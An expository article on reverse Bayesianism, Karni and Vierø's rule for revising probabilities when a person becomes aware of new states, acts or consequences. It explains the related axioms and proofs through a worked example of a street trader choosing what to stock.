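# Reverse Bayesianism and unchanged choice when an agent discovers a new possibility

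## What Bayesian theory could not say about new possibilities

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for revising beliefs when a person becomes aware of a possibility they had never considered. The new possibility may take some probability, but the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities stay the same. If rain was half as likely as sunshine before the discovery, it is still half as likely as sunshine afterwards. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the rule in 2013, within a theory in which a discovery that brings no other knowledge also leaves a person's old choices unchanged. Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational belief and choice under uncertainty, had a precise rule for learning that a known possibility is true or false, but none for learning that a possibility exists.

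### States, acts and beliefs

Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice from states, consequences and acts. A state is one way the world could turn out, described in as much detail as the choice requires. States exclude one another, and together they make up the state space, which should cover everything that could happen. A consequence is what the person ends up with. An act is an option, defined as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* that Savage's theory assumes the person already knows all the possible acts and all the possible consequences of each.

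A street trader decides each morning whether to stock ice cream or umbrellas. She thinks the day will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, with the probabilities shown. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much she values each consequence.

| | Sun (0.5) | Cloud (0.3) | Rain (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 10 | 40 | 150 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Stocking ice cream has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 62, and stocking umbrellas has 5 + 12 + 30 = 47, so she stocks ice cream.

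Economists cannot observe the trader's probabilities, so they infer them from her preferences, most simply with a bet. Glymour (1980) explains the reasoning in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*. If u is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket that returns u + v when a proposition is true and nothing when it is false, her expected gain at that price is zero, so her probability for the proposition must be u/(u + v). For example, if the trader will pay at most 2 for a ticket that returns 10 when it rains, her probability for rain is 0.2. Glymour doubts the method because people may like or dislike risk for its own sake, and because offering a bet may itself change what they believe. The second problem is acute for possibilities the trader has not considered, because offering her a bet on hail brings hail to her attention.

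Preferences also reveal which states a person rules out. Suppose it is July, and the trader can describe a snowy day but is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what they yield if it snows. Snow is then a null state for her, meaning its consequences never affect her preferences. Under expected utility, a null state has probability zero.

### Why conditioning cannot admit a new state

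Bayesians revise beliefs by conditionalisation. When a person learns that A is true, her new probability for B should equal her old conditional probability of B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Suppose the trader hears a reliable forecast that there will be no sun. The remaining states had a total probability of 0.5, so cloud rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and rain to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Ice cream now has an expected utility of 24 and umbrellas have 84, so she changes her stock. Cloud is still one and a half times as likely as rain, as it was before the forecast. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe this as conservative change, in which the person becomes certain of what she has learned and her probabilities conditional on it stay fixed.

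Now suppose that the trader comes from a place where it never hails, and a neighbour mentions hail. Her three probabilities already add up to 1, so if she adds hail as a fourth state and keeps the other numbers, hail gets probability 0, and no evidence can raise it. Romanovskiy (2022) gives the short proof in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*. The probability of hail given evidence E is P(hail and E)/P(E), and the numerator cannot be larger than P(hail), which is 0. If she hears thunder, to which she had given a probability of 0.1, the probability of hail is 0/0.1 = 0. If she finds lumps of ice on the awning that only hail could have put there, that evidence also had probability 0, and the formula would require her to divide by zero. Conditioning removes states and rescales the probabilities of those that remain, but it cannot add a state.

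Before the neighbour spoke, the trader assigned hail no probability, not even zero, because nothing in her state space corresponded to it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, make the same point about scientific theories, which have neither a prior nor a posterior probability in the model until someone introduces them. One can avoid the difficulty by supposing that a rational agent has already assigned probabilities to every possible proposition, including those about theories nobody has thought of. Romanovskiy observes that such an agent's awareness could not grow. The supposition also gives the trader no advice, since she is not such an agent.

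### Uncertainty and unawareness

A trader who does not know whether it will rain is uncertain, while one who has never conceived of hail is unaware of it. Information about the weather reduces her uncertainty by shrinking her state space, whereas the neighbour's remark about hail removes her unawareness by enlarging it. Unawareness also differs from knowing of something without understanding it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, but she was unaware of it because she had never foreseen such a disease.

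How strictly to draw the line depends on the purpose. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on decisions with unknown possibilities, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This takes in ordinary forgetfulness as well as missing concepts. One of their cases, a stylised version of an Australian episode of the 1920s, concerns a conservationist who may release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind in Australia ended badly.)

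Awareness growth is a change after which a person can describe possibilities that she could not describe before. It comes in two basic forms, which can occur together:

- An expansion adds states outside the old state space. The trader's discovery of hail is one. She had taken sun, cloud and rain to be exhaustive, and they were not.
- A refinement splits old states into finer ones. If the trader realises that wind ruins umbrellas, "rain" divides into rain with wind and rain without. The old list was exhaustive but too coarse.

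In a refinement, the trader can keep the probability of rain at 0.2 and only has to divide it between windy and calm rain, though her old beliefs don't determine how. In an expansion, she must lower the probability of at least one old state to give hail a positive probability.

### The problem of new theories

Philosophers of science encountered this problem before economists formalized it, because scientists keep proposing theories that their predecessors never considered. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised it with Savage in remarks published in 1962 and posted online as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Barnard said that probabilities sum to one only if all the possibilities are counted, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

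Glymour's 1980 chapter showed the trouble with a historical case. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Physicists were already certain of the anomaly, so its probability was 1, both on its own and given the new theory. Conditioning on it therefore multiplies the theory's probability by 1/1, leaving it unchanged, yet physicists found the argument very forceful. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The counterpart problem is to explain how general relativity got a probability in the first place. John Earman discussed it in a 1992 book as the problem of new theories. Glymour considered the reply that an ideal Bayesian would never face a novel theory, and rejected it as beside the point. Bayesians wanted to explain how good scientists reason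 by treating them as approximately ideal, and good scientists face novel theories all the time.

The obvious repair is to reserve some probability for "none of the above", often called the catch-all hypothesis. The trader might give 0.45 to sun, 0.27 to cloud, 0.18 to rain and 0.10 to something else. When she learns of hail, she takes its probability from the reserve and can leave her other probabilities unchanged. Earman, whom Wenmackers and Romeijn quote, called such a reserve "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories".

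Earman objected to this approach, partly because the reserve shrinks with each discovery. If the trader gives each discovery half of what remains in the reserve, hail gets 0.05, the next new kind of weather 0.025 and the one after that 0.0125. Later possibilities start with less probability merely because they were discovered later. He also thought that taking probability from a catch-all poorly describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones.

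The reserve is also hard to use. To condition on evidence, a person needs the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis, and it is unclear what probability thunder should have given "something else". Glymour met this problem when he tried to work out what probability scientists would have given to old evidence had they not known it. The sum he needed included a term for the case in which every listed theory is false, and dropping that term made the probabilities incoherent. The reserve is no easier to use in decisions. An act is supposed to assign a consequence to every state, but the trader cannot say what consequence ice cream has under "something else", which could be hail that might smash the stall or a warm fog that leaves trade as it was.

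Some philosophers have therefore kept the catch-all but given it no numerical probability. Abner Shimony suggested this in 1970, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn, who develop their own version. Romanovskiy agrees that a workable catch-all must neither have a definite prior probability nor assign a definite probability to the evidence, and adds that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail. A catch-all without a numerical probability leaves room for new possibilities, but it does not determine how much probability the trader should give hail on hearing of it.

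### Unawareness inside a single state space

In economists' usual models of knowledge, a person who does not know something knows that she does not know it. That is wrong for someone who has a house built and never imagines that city regulations could forbid the driveway she wants. Economists hoped to represent such unawareness without changing the state space, so they built models in which people could fail to know that they did not know something. Dekel and colleagues proved that weakening the assumptions about knowledge in this way is not enough to represent unawareness.

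Their argument is short. Let Ω be the whole state space, K(E) the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred, and U(E) the set of states in which she is unaware of E. They impose three conditions:

- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular. She may suspect that she is missing something, but she cannot name it.
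- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Suppose that in some state the trader is unaware of hail. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of the event "I am unaware of hail". Plausibility, applied to that event, implies that she does not know that she does not know it. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of hail" is true in every state, so as an event it is Ω. The trader therefore does not know Ω. With ¬ for "not", the chain is U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω). Standard models assume necessitation, which means that agents know whatever is true in every state. Under necessitation ¬K(Ω) is empty, so U(E) is also empty, and there is no state in which the trader is unaware of hail or any other event.

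In *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023), Rathke replies that an agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use that property to refute the model. But dropping necessitation does not remove the difficulty, because Dekel and colleagues also derive their result from a much weaker property, that someone who is aware of hail knows trivial truths such as "if it hails, it hails". Under this weaker property, an agent who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Rathke proposes a revised form of necessitation that leaves room for unawareness. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), Fritz and Lederman object more broadly. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard state spaces may well fail for one, but that there is no reason to think they fail for the other two.

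Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to each state serving as both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the trader has never thought of hail, her states should contain neither "it hails" nor "it does not hail", while each of the analyst's must contain one or the other. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) responded with a generalised state-space model that allows several people to be unaware of different things.

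A simpler theory of discovery uses two state spaces, one for the trader before she hears of hail and one for afterwards. Within each she is an ordinary Bayesian, and the model need not represent any thoughts she has about her own unawareness. Karni and Vierø took this approach. It leaves open how the two spaces are connected.

The probability axioms do not determine which of the trader's old beliefs and choices should carry over after she discovers hail. If she gives hail a probability of 0.1, she could shrink her old probabilities in proportion, to 0.45 for sun, 0.27 for cloud and 0.18 for rain. She could also take the whole amount from rain, leaving sun at 0.5, cloud at 0.3 and rain at 0.1. Both sets of numbers are coherent, but they lead to different choices. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that pays 10 if the day is cloudy and a ticket that pays 18 if it rains, each paying nothing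 otherwise. Before the discovery she preferred the rain ticket, which had an expected value of 3.6 against 3 for the cloud ticket. With the proportional numbers she still prefers it, by 3.24 to 2.7. With the others she switches to the cloud ticket, by 3 to 1.8, although she could describe both tickets before she had heard of hail and neither pays anything if it hails.

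## Karni and Vierø's 2013 model and its axioms of unchanged choice

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) connected a person's state space before a discovery with her state space afterwards. They built both spaces from the acts and consequences she is aware of, so each discovery changes the space in a definite way. They also added axioms about which of her preferences must carry over.

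### States built from acts and consequences

Savage took the states as given and defined acts as functions from states to consequences. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the working paper that became the article, Karni and Vierø (2010) start instead with a finite set F of feasible acts, which are the options the person could actually take, and a finite set C of feasible consequences. A state is a function from F to C, so it assigns one consequence to each act. The set of all such functions is the conceivable state space, written C^F.

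Each column of the trader's table is a state in this sense. If each number stands for a different consequence, "sun" is just the function that assigns 100 to ice cream and 10 to umbrellas. In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) argues that if two background conditions have the same consequences for every act, there is no reason for a theory of choice to treat them as different states. He also points out that a state is a list of counterfactuals. The trader can stock only one thing a day, so she observes what that stock earned but never the whole state.

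A smaller version of her problem makes the states easy to count. Suppose she distinguishes only two consequences, a profit and a loss.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | profit | loss | profit | loss |
| Umbrellas | profit | profit | loss | loss |

With n consequences and m acts there are n^m functions, which here gives 2² = 4 states.

The trader need not believe that all four states are possible. Those she rules out are null, and the rest make up what Karni and Vierø call the feasible state space, S(F, C). The feasible state space depends on the person's beliefs, as Karni shows with an example of Savage's. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Savage posited two states, good and rotten. Karni derives the states from three acts: breaking the egg into the bowl, breaking it into a saucer, and throwing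 it away. Using the bowl can yield a six-egg omelette or none. Using the saucer can yield a six-egg or a five-egg omelette, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing the egg away always yields a five-egg omelette. That makes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states, and in two of them the egg would prove good if broken into one container but rotten if broken into the other. A cook who thinks that breaking the egg into either container infallibly shows whether it is good treats those two states as null, which leaves Savage's good and rotten states.

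### New consequences, new acts and new links

In this model, when the trader hears about hail, this counts as learning of a new consequence, a wrecked stall. The four old states remain, and five new ones join them, for a total of 3² = 9.

| | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | wreck | wreck | profit | loss | wreck |
| Umbrellas | profit | loss | wreck | wreck | wreck |

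This is an expansion. If hail merely kept customers away, so that either stock made a loss, it would not expand the conceivable state space, because s4 already covers that case. Karni and Vierø's historical example of a new consequence is Columbus's voyage. Columbus could consider sinking, turning back, losing ships or reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never heard of.

A new act instead refines the state space by splitting each old state. Suppose the trader learns that she could stock raincoats, which may also make a profit or a loss. Each state now assigns one of two consequences to each of three acts, so there are 2³ = 8 states. The old s1, in which ice cream and umbrellas both make a profit, becomes an event containing two states, one in which raincoats make a profit and one in which they make a loss. The other three old states split in the same way. Karni and Vierø give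 the example of Fermi's first artificial nuclear chain reaction in 1942, a new way of producing electricity and explosions, which people had long known about.

The trader can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence she already knows about. Suppose she is certain that umbrellas never make a loss. Then s3 and s4 are null, and only s1 and s2 are feasible. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) calculate the number of feasible states by multiplying the numbers of consequences that the person thinks each act can have, which here gives 2 × 1 = 2. If a dry summer convinces her that umbrellas can make a loss after all, s3 and s4 become non-null. The feasible state space grows from two states to four, while the conceivable state space stays at four.

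Strictly speaking, the trader has not become aware of anything new in this case, because she could already describe a loss on umbrellas and believed it impossible. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, explains how giving an event probability zero differs in behaviour from being unaware of it. Someone who gives the event probability zero is certain that it will not happen and would bet all her wealth against it, whereas someone who is unaware of it is also unaware of its negation and acts as if both were null. Karni and Vierø include new links in their theory because conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero in either case.

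Their example of a new link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one could lead to the other. How we classify such a case depends partly on how we describe it. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a later generalisation of the theory, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) treat the germs that mosquitoes carry as a new consequence of exposure to mosquitoes. Discovering this consequence made a previously null event non-null.

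### The acts that the axioms compare

We can learn little about the trader's probabilities from her choices between two or three kinds of stock. Karni and Vierø therefore assume that she can rank all conceivable acts, meaning all functions from conceivable states to lotteries over C. A lottery gives each consequence a known chance. One conceivable act, in effect a bet on how the feasible acts would turn out, yields a profit in s2, a loss in s3 and a coin toss between the two in every other state.

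Adding raincoats enlarges the state space because none of the four old states determines what raincoats would earn. A bet adds no new states, since, as Karni and Vierø (2013) explain in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, the state already determines what a bet pays. Many conceivable acts are purely hypothetical, which is one source of later objections to the construction.

### Expected utility at each level of awareness

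Five axioms apply separately to the trader's preferences before and after a discovery. The notation f ⪰ g means that she finds f at least as good as g, and f ≻ g means that she strictly prefers f. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives the outcome of f with chance α and the outcome of h with chance 1 − α.

| Axiom | Requirement | A trader who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ⪰ is complete and transitive | She prefers ice cream to umbrellas, umbrellas to raincoats, and raincoats to ice cream |
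| Archimedean | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β between 0 and 1 | She ranks a profit above a loss and a loss above a wreck, but prefers a certain loss to a profit with any chance of a wreck, however small |
| Independence | f ⪰ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ⪰ αg + (1 − α)h, for every h and every α above 0 and up to 1 | She prefers ice cream to umbrellas, but reverses this if a coin toss may close the market and leave her with a loss whatever she stocks |
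| Monotonicity | For any non-null event E, putting lottery p in place of an act's outcomes on E is at least as good as putting q there if and only if p ⪰ q | She prefers a profit to a loss, except when umbrellas fail, because her brother sells umbrellas and she would rather share his bad luck |
| Nontriviality | f ≻ g for some f and g | She is indifferent between all acts |

A person who satisfies all five axioms maximises expected utility with a single probability measure. But these axioms allow her to use entirely different probabilities and utilities after a discovery. To rule this out, Karni and Vierø needed further axioms that compare preferences across levels of awareness.

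### Invariant risk preferences

A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so her ranking of constant acts depends only on her attitude to known chances. The axiom of invariant risk preferences fixes this ranking. Let C and C′ be the sets of consequences before and after a discovery, and ⪰ and ⪰′ the corresponding preferences. For all lotteries p and q over consequences that belong to both sets,

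p ⪰ q if and only if p ⪰′ q.

Suppose a trader can earn 100, 40 or nothing, and prefers a certain 40 to a coin toss between 100 and nothing. After she hears that hail can wreck a stall, earning nothing seems less bad, and she now prefers the coin toss. Neither option could wreck her stall, and the chances are the same as before, so the axiom rules out this change in preference.

The linking axiom changed between drafts. In the March 2012 version of *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø used an axiom called "act independence", which they motivated by the idea that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs don't change. The September revision and the published article use invariant risk preferences instead. Chakravarty and colleagues later used "act independence" for an unrelated assumption, that the results of different acts are statistically independent.

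Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that the axiom of invariant risk preferences follows from the expected-utility axioms and awareness consistency, so the theory does not need it as a separate axiom. Suppose the agent discovers a new consequence, and two acts yield p and q respectively in all the old states and the same lottery r in the new ones. Awareness consistency implies that these acts rank as p and q did before the discovery. By monotonicity, they also rank as p and q do after it. The two rankings of p and q must therefore be the same, so the trader who switches to the coin toss also violates awareness consistency or one of the five axioms in the table.

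### Awareness consistency

For new consequences, let S be the set of non-null states before the discovery and S* the set afterwards, with S contained in S*. Let f and g be acts on the old state space, f* and g* acts on the new one, and ⪰* her preferences after the discovery. Awareness consistency is the following condition:

If f* = f and g* = g on S, and f* = g* on the states in S* but not in S, then f ⪰ g if and only if f* ⪰* g*.

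Under this axiom, her preferences conditional on the old states stay the same. This excludes the trader who takes all of hail's probability from rain and so switches from the rain ticket, which pays 18, to the cloud ticket, which pays 10. As long as both tickets pay the same amount in hail, even 50, she must still prefer the rain ticket. Karni and Vierø compare the axiom to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts does not depend on their outcomes in the states where they agree.

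A new act requires a different formulation, because the old states no longer exist as single states. For each old state s, let E(s) be the event containing all the new states that agree with s about the old acts. Karni and Vierø call the axiom for this case projection consistency. For any two old non-null states s and t and any lotteries p, q, r and u,

(p on s, r on t) ⪰ (q on s, u on t) if and only if (p on E(s), r on E(t)) ⪰′ (q on E(s), u on E(t)),

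where the two acts on each side agree everywhere else. Suppose raincoats would earn 100 in windy rain and nothing in any other weather, and the trader thinks that wind comes only with rain. Learning of raincoats splits rain into two non-null states and leaves sun and cloud with one each. Before the discovery she preferred a ticket paying 10 if it is cloudy to one paying 10 if it rains. If she then prefers the rain ticket because rain now appears twice on her list, she violates projection consistency. Some theories do allow for such a person. As Karni and Vierø point out, in a 2010 model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin the probabilities of the parts of an event can add up to more than the event had before it was split.

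For new links, Karni and Vierø restate the condition they used for new consequences, holding the conceivable state space fixed, and call it updating consistency. Their later paper on probabilistic sophistication describes a person who violates it. Applied to the trader, the example is a choice between a job with a guaranteed wage of 40 and her stall, which earns either 100 or nothing. She takes the job because it spares her any disappointment. Then she learns that on some days when the stall would earn nothing, her employer would not pay her either. Both options yield nothing in the newly possible state, so the axiom requires her still to prefer the job. But the job no longer protects her from disappointment, so she may choose the stall for the chance of earning 100. The paper proposes weaker axioms that allow her to switch.

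The same condition applies in reverse, when a person learns that a link she believed in does not exist. Karni and Vierø call this version Bayesian updating. For example, if a trader prefers the rain ticket to the cloud ticket, and both pay nothing in sun, the condition doesn't allow her to switch to the cloud ticket after a reliable forecast that there will be no sun.

### Choice invariance and the reason for it

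Applied to new acts and new consequences, these axioms express choice invariance, the principle that awareness growth that brings no other knowledge leaves a person's choices unchanged in every decision problem she could have described before it. She could have described a problem if the old states and consequences were enough to specify what each option yields. After a refinement, her old description is still complete. For example, umbrellas yield 150 in rain whether or not it is windy. After an expansion, the description is incomplete because it does not specify what the options yield in hail. She still faces the old problem only if all the options yield the same in hail.

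Without this restriction, the requirement would be unreasonable. Suppose the trader gives hail a probability of 0.1 and shrinks her other probabilities in proportion. The old states contribute 0.9 × 62 = 55.8 to the expected utility of ice cream and 0.9 × 47 = 42.3 to that of umbrellas. If hail would wreck the stall whatever she stocked, at a utility of −200, both totals fall by 20 and she still stocks ice cream, by 35.8 to 22.3. If umbrellas would instead shield the stall and sell well, with a utility of 150 in hail, their total rises to 57.3 and she should stock them, even though her relative probabilities for sun, cloud and rain have not changed.

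Karni and Vierø work through a similar reversal. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the theory, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) proved that the theory allows arbitrary reversals among feasible acts when a person discovers a new consequence, even if an observer knows how she ranks every consequence. Awareness consistency therefore does little to determine whether the trader will keep stocking ice cream after she hears of hail. It constrains only her choices between bets that pay the same if it hails. Discovering a new act splits the old states into parts, but it can't reverse her preference between two old feasible acts, because each of those acts has the same consequence in every part of an old state.

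The argument for choice invariance is that the neighbour's remark about hail gives the trader no evidence about whether cloud is likelier than rain, and no reason to value a payment of 10 or 18 differently. She therefore has no basis for reversing her choice between the two tickets. Karni and Vierø argue that although the discovery shows her old model of the world was wrong about what could happen, she need not discard it, because she can still use it in the larger state space.

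They also wanted a theory that makes predictions. In their later paper they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that under the standard theory of consumer choice, someone who knows all of a person's preferences among n goods can infer nothing about her preferences once a new good appears. He called a theory that could not use such information "a remarkably empty one". With choice invariance, an economist who knows the trader's old preferences can predict some of her new ones. This makes the axiom useful, but it does not prove that a rational person must obey it, and philosophers have since looked for arguments that would prove this.

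The condition that the discovery brings no other knowledge can easily fail. Karni and colleagues point out that the 2013 theory implicitly assumes that no old non-null state becomes null, and give the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is aware of two consequences, being fit to compete next month and being fit only next year. He believes that without the drug he will have to wait until next year, and that with it he has an even chance of being ready next month. Then he learns that the drug is highly addictive, so that taking it rules out next month and may end his career. The new consequence expands his conceivable state space from four states to nine, but the news also makes one of his two feasible states null. Before, he was indifferent between a bet that the drug would have him ready next month and an equal bet that it would have him ready next year,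 with both bets void if the drug ended his career. Now he prefers the bet on next year. This switch violates the 2013 axiom as a condition on preferences, but he has good reason for it, because he has also learned something about the old possibilities.

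## How the 2013 theorems are proved

The axioms in the 2013 theory concern preferences, but reverse Bayesianism is a rule about probabilities. Karni and Vierø connected the two with three theorems, one each for new consequences, new acts and new links. Under each theorem, a person satisfies the axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, values the old consequences as before, and revises her probabilities by the rule in this table.

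| Discovery | Axiom linking old and new preferences | Rule for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| New consequence | Awareness consistency | π*(s)/π*(t) = π(s)/π(t) for all s and t in S |
| New act | Projection consistency | π′(E(s))/π′(E(t)) = π(s)/π(t) for all s and t in S |
| New link | Updating consistency | π*(s)/π*(t) = π(s)/π(t) for all s and t that are non-null both before and after |

The agent's probability measure before the discovery is π. Her measure afterwards is π* if she discovers a new consequence or link, and π′ if she discovers a new act. S is the set of old non-null states, and E(s) is the event made up of the states into which a new act splits the old state s. All three theorems also assume invariant risk preferences and the five expected-utility axioms.

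The rules extend from states to events, because an event's probability is the sum of its states' probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the general form, π*(A)/π*(B) = π(A)/π(B) for any old events A and B.

Suppose that in her smaller problem the trader assigns probability 0.4 to s1, in which both umbrellas and ice cream make a profit; 0.3 to s2, in which only umbrellas do; 0.2 to s3, in which only ice cream does; and 0.1 to s4, in which neither does. Under the theorems, the probabilities of these four states must stay in the ratio 4:3:2:1 whatever she discovers, provided she learns nothing else.

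### Probabilities at one level of awareness

The proofs start from a theorem that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. If a person's preferences satisfy the five expected-utility axioms, then there are a utility function U and a probability measure π such that

f ⪰ g if and only if Σ U(f(s))π(s) ≥ Σ U(g(s))π(s),

where each sum runs over all the states and U(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f yields in s. Only one measure π will do. The utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

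Weak order, the Archimedean axiom and independence together imply that the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* presents this as a separate theorem and notes that the terms don't contain separate probabilities. Monotonicity then implies that the trader ranks lotteries the same way in every non-null state, so the term for each of these states is a positive multiple of one function U. The multipliers, scaled to add up to 1, are her probabilities.

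That last step assumes, by convention, that utility has the same scale in every state. The measure π is unique only under this assumption. If bets on s1 count twice as much for the trader as bets on s2, she may think s1 is twice as likely, or she may think the two equally likely and care twice as much about money in s1, and her choices would be the same in either case.

| Axiom | Contribution to the proof | What fails without it |
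|---|---|---|
| Weak order | All acts have a place in one ranking | Assigning one number to each act cannot represent a ranking with cycles or gaps |
| Archimedean | The ranking fits a scale of ordinary numbers | If she refuses any chance of a wreck, however small, no finite utility for a wreck is low enough |
| Independence | The value of an act is a sum over states | An outcome that two acts share can affect her choice between them |
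| Monotonicity | All the terms use the same utility function | Utility varies with the state, and probability does not separate from it |
| Nontriviality | The utility function is not constant | She is indifferent between all acts, and every measure fits her preferences equally well |

### New consequences

Suppose the trader hears that hail can wreck her stall. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem yields U and π for her old preferences and U* and π* for her new ones, but by itself it doesn't relate the two pairs.

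The agent ranks constant acts by U before the discovery and by U* afterwards. The invariant risk preferences axiom requires the two rankings to agree on all lotteries over the old consequences. Two expected-utility functions that rank every lottery alike can differ only in zero and unit, so U* = bU + a on these lotteries, for some b > 0. Changing the zero and unit of U* does not affect any choice, so we can choose them to make U* equal to U for the old consequences. The axiom does not restrict the utility of a wrecked stall, which is a new consequence.

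Now take two acts f and g on the old states. Extend them to acts f* and g* that yield the same as each other in every new state. After the discovery, the trader finds f* at least as good as g* if and only if

Σ_S U(f(s))π*(s) + N ≥ Σ_S U(g(s))π*(s) + N,

where Σ_S is a sum over the old states in S and N is what the new states contribute. Since N is the same on both sides, it cancels. This step depends on independence. As Karni and Vierø explain in their later paper, the shared terms cancel because the 2013 representation is separable across states.

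By awareness consistency, she finds f* at least as good as g* exactly when she found f at least as good as g. The following two inequalities must therefore hold for the same pairs of acts:

Σ_S U(f(s))π(s) ≥ Σ_S U(g(s))π(s)

Σ_S U(f(s))π*(s) ≥ Σ_S U(g(s))π*(s)

The probabilities in the second inequality add up to π*(S), which is less than 1 if the new states have any probability. Dividing both sides by π*(S) turns them into a probability measure on S without affecting which side is larger. This measure and π both represent the trader's old preferences with the same utility function U. Since only one measure can do so, they must be equal:

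π(s) = π*(s)/π*(S) for every s in S.

In other words, her new measure conditioned on the old state space is her old measure. Dividing one state's equation by another's shows that the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

If the new states take a total probability of 0.2, then π*(S) is 0.8, and the trader multiplies each old probability by 0.8.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Five new states together |
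|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| After | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Without awareness consistency, she could take the whole 0.2 from s2, leaving the old states with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and still satisfy the other six axioms. But suppose one ticket has a utility of 10 in s2, another has a utility of 14 in s3, and each has a utility of 0 in every other state. She used to prefer the first ticket, with an expected utility of 3 against 2.8, and now she would prefer the second, with 2.8 against 1.

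The proof also relies on the assumption that old non-null states remain non-null, which failed in the athlete's case. If the news about hail ruled out s4, π*(s4) would be 0, and the formula would give s4 an old probability of 0 instead of 0.1.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed that the invariant risk preferences axiom is redundant, and Karni and Vierø gave a proof without it in their 2020 generalisation with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey. The proof compares a bet on one state with a lottery. Before the discovery, the trader is indifferent between an act that yields a profit in s1 and a loss in the other states, and an act that yields a profit with a known chance of 0.4 in every state and a loss otherwise. The proof extends both acts so that they yield a loss in all five new states, and awareness consistency implies that she is still indifferent. The first act now gives her a profit with probability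 π*(s1), and the second with probability 0.4 × π*(S). She still prefers a profit to a loss, because awareness consistency also applies to an act that yields a profit throughout S and one that yields a loss throughout S. Indifference therefore requires π*(s1) = 0.4 × π*(S), which is 0.32 when the new states have a total probability of 0.2. The same comparison works for each of the other states in S.

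### New acts

Learning about raincoats adds no consequences, so the axiom of invariant risk preferences again lets us use one utility function U for the trader before and after. We then use projection consistency to compare acts that differ on two old states, s and t, with acts that differ in the same way on the events E(s) and E(t).

Suppose that one act is better than another by a units of utility in s, worse by b units in t, and the same everywhere else. The terms for the other states cancel. She finds the first act at least as good if and only if

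aπ(s) ≥ bπ(t) before the discovery, and aπ′(E(s)) ≥ bπ′(E(t)) afterwards.

Projection consistency requires these inequalities to agree for every a and b that her lotteries can produce. Since lotteries can mix a good and a bad consequence in any proportion, we can choose a and b to make her indifferent before the discovery. She must then be indifferent afterwards, which is possible only if π′(E(s))/π′(E(t)) = π(s)/π(t).

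For example, the trader is indifferent between a ticket with a utility of 3 in s1 and a ticket with a utility of 4 in s2, because both have an expected utility of 1.2. If she is still indifferent after learning about raincoats, then 3π′(E(s1)) = 4π′(E(s2)), so the probabilities of E(s1) and E(s2) are in the ratio 4:3. Similar pairs of tickets give the ratios for s3 and s4.

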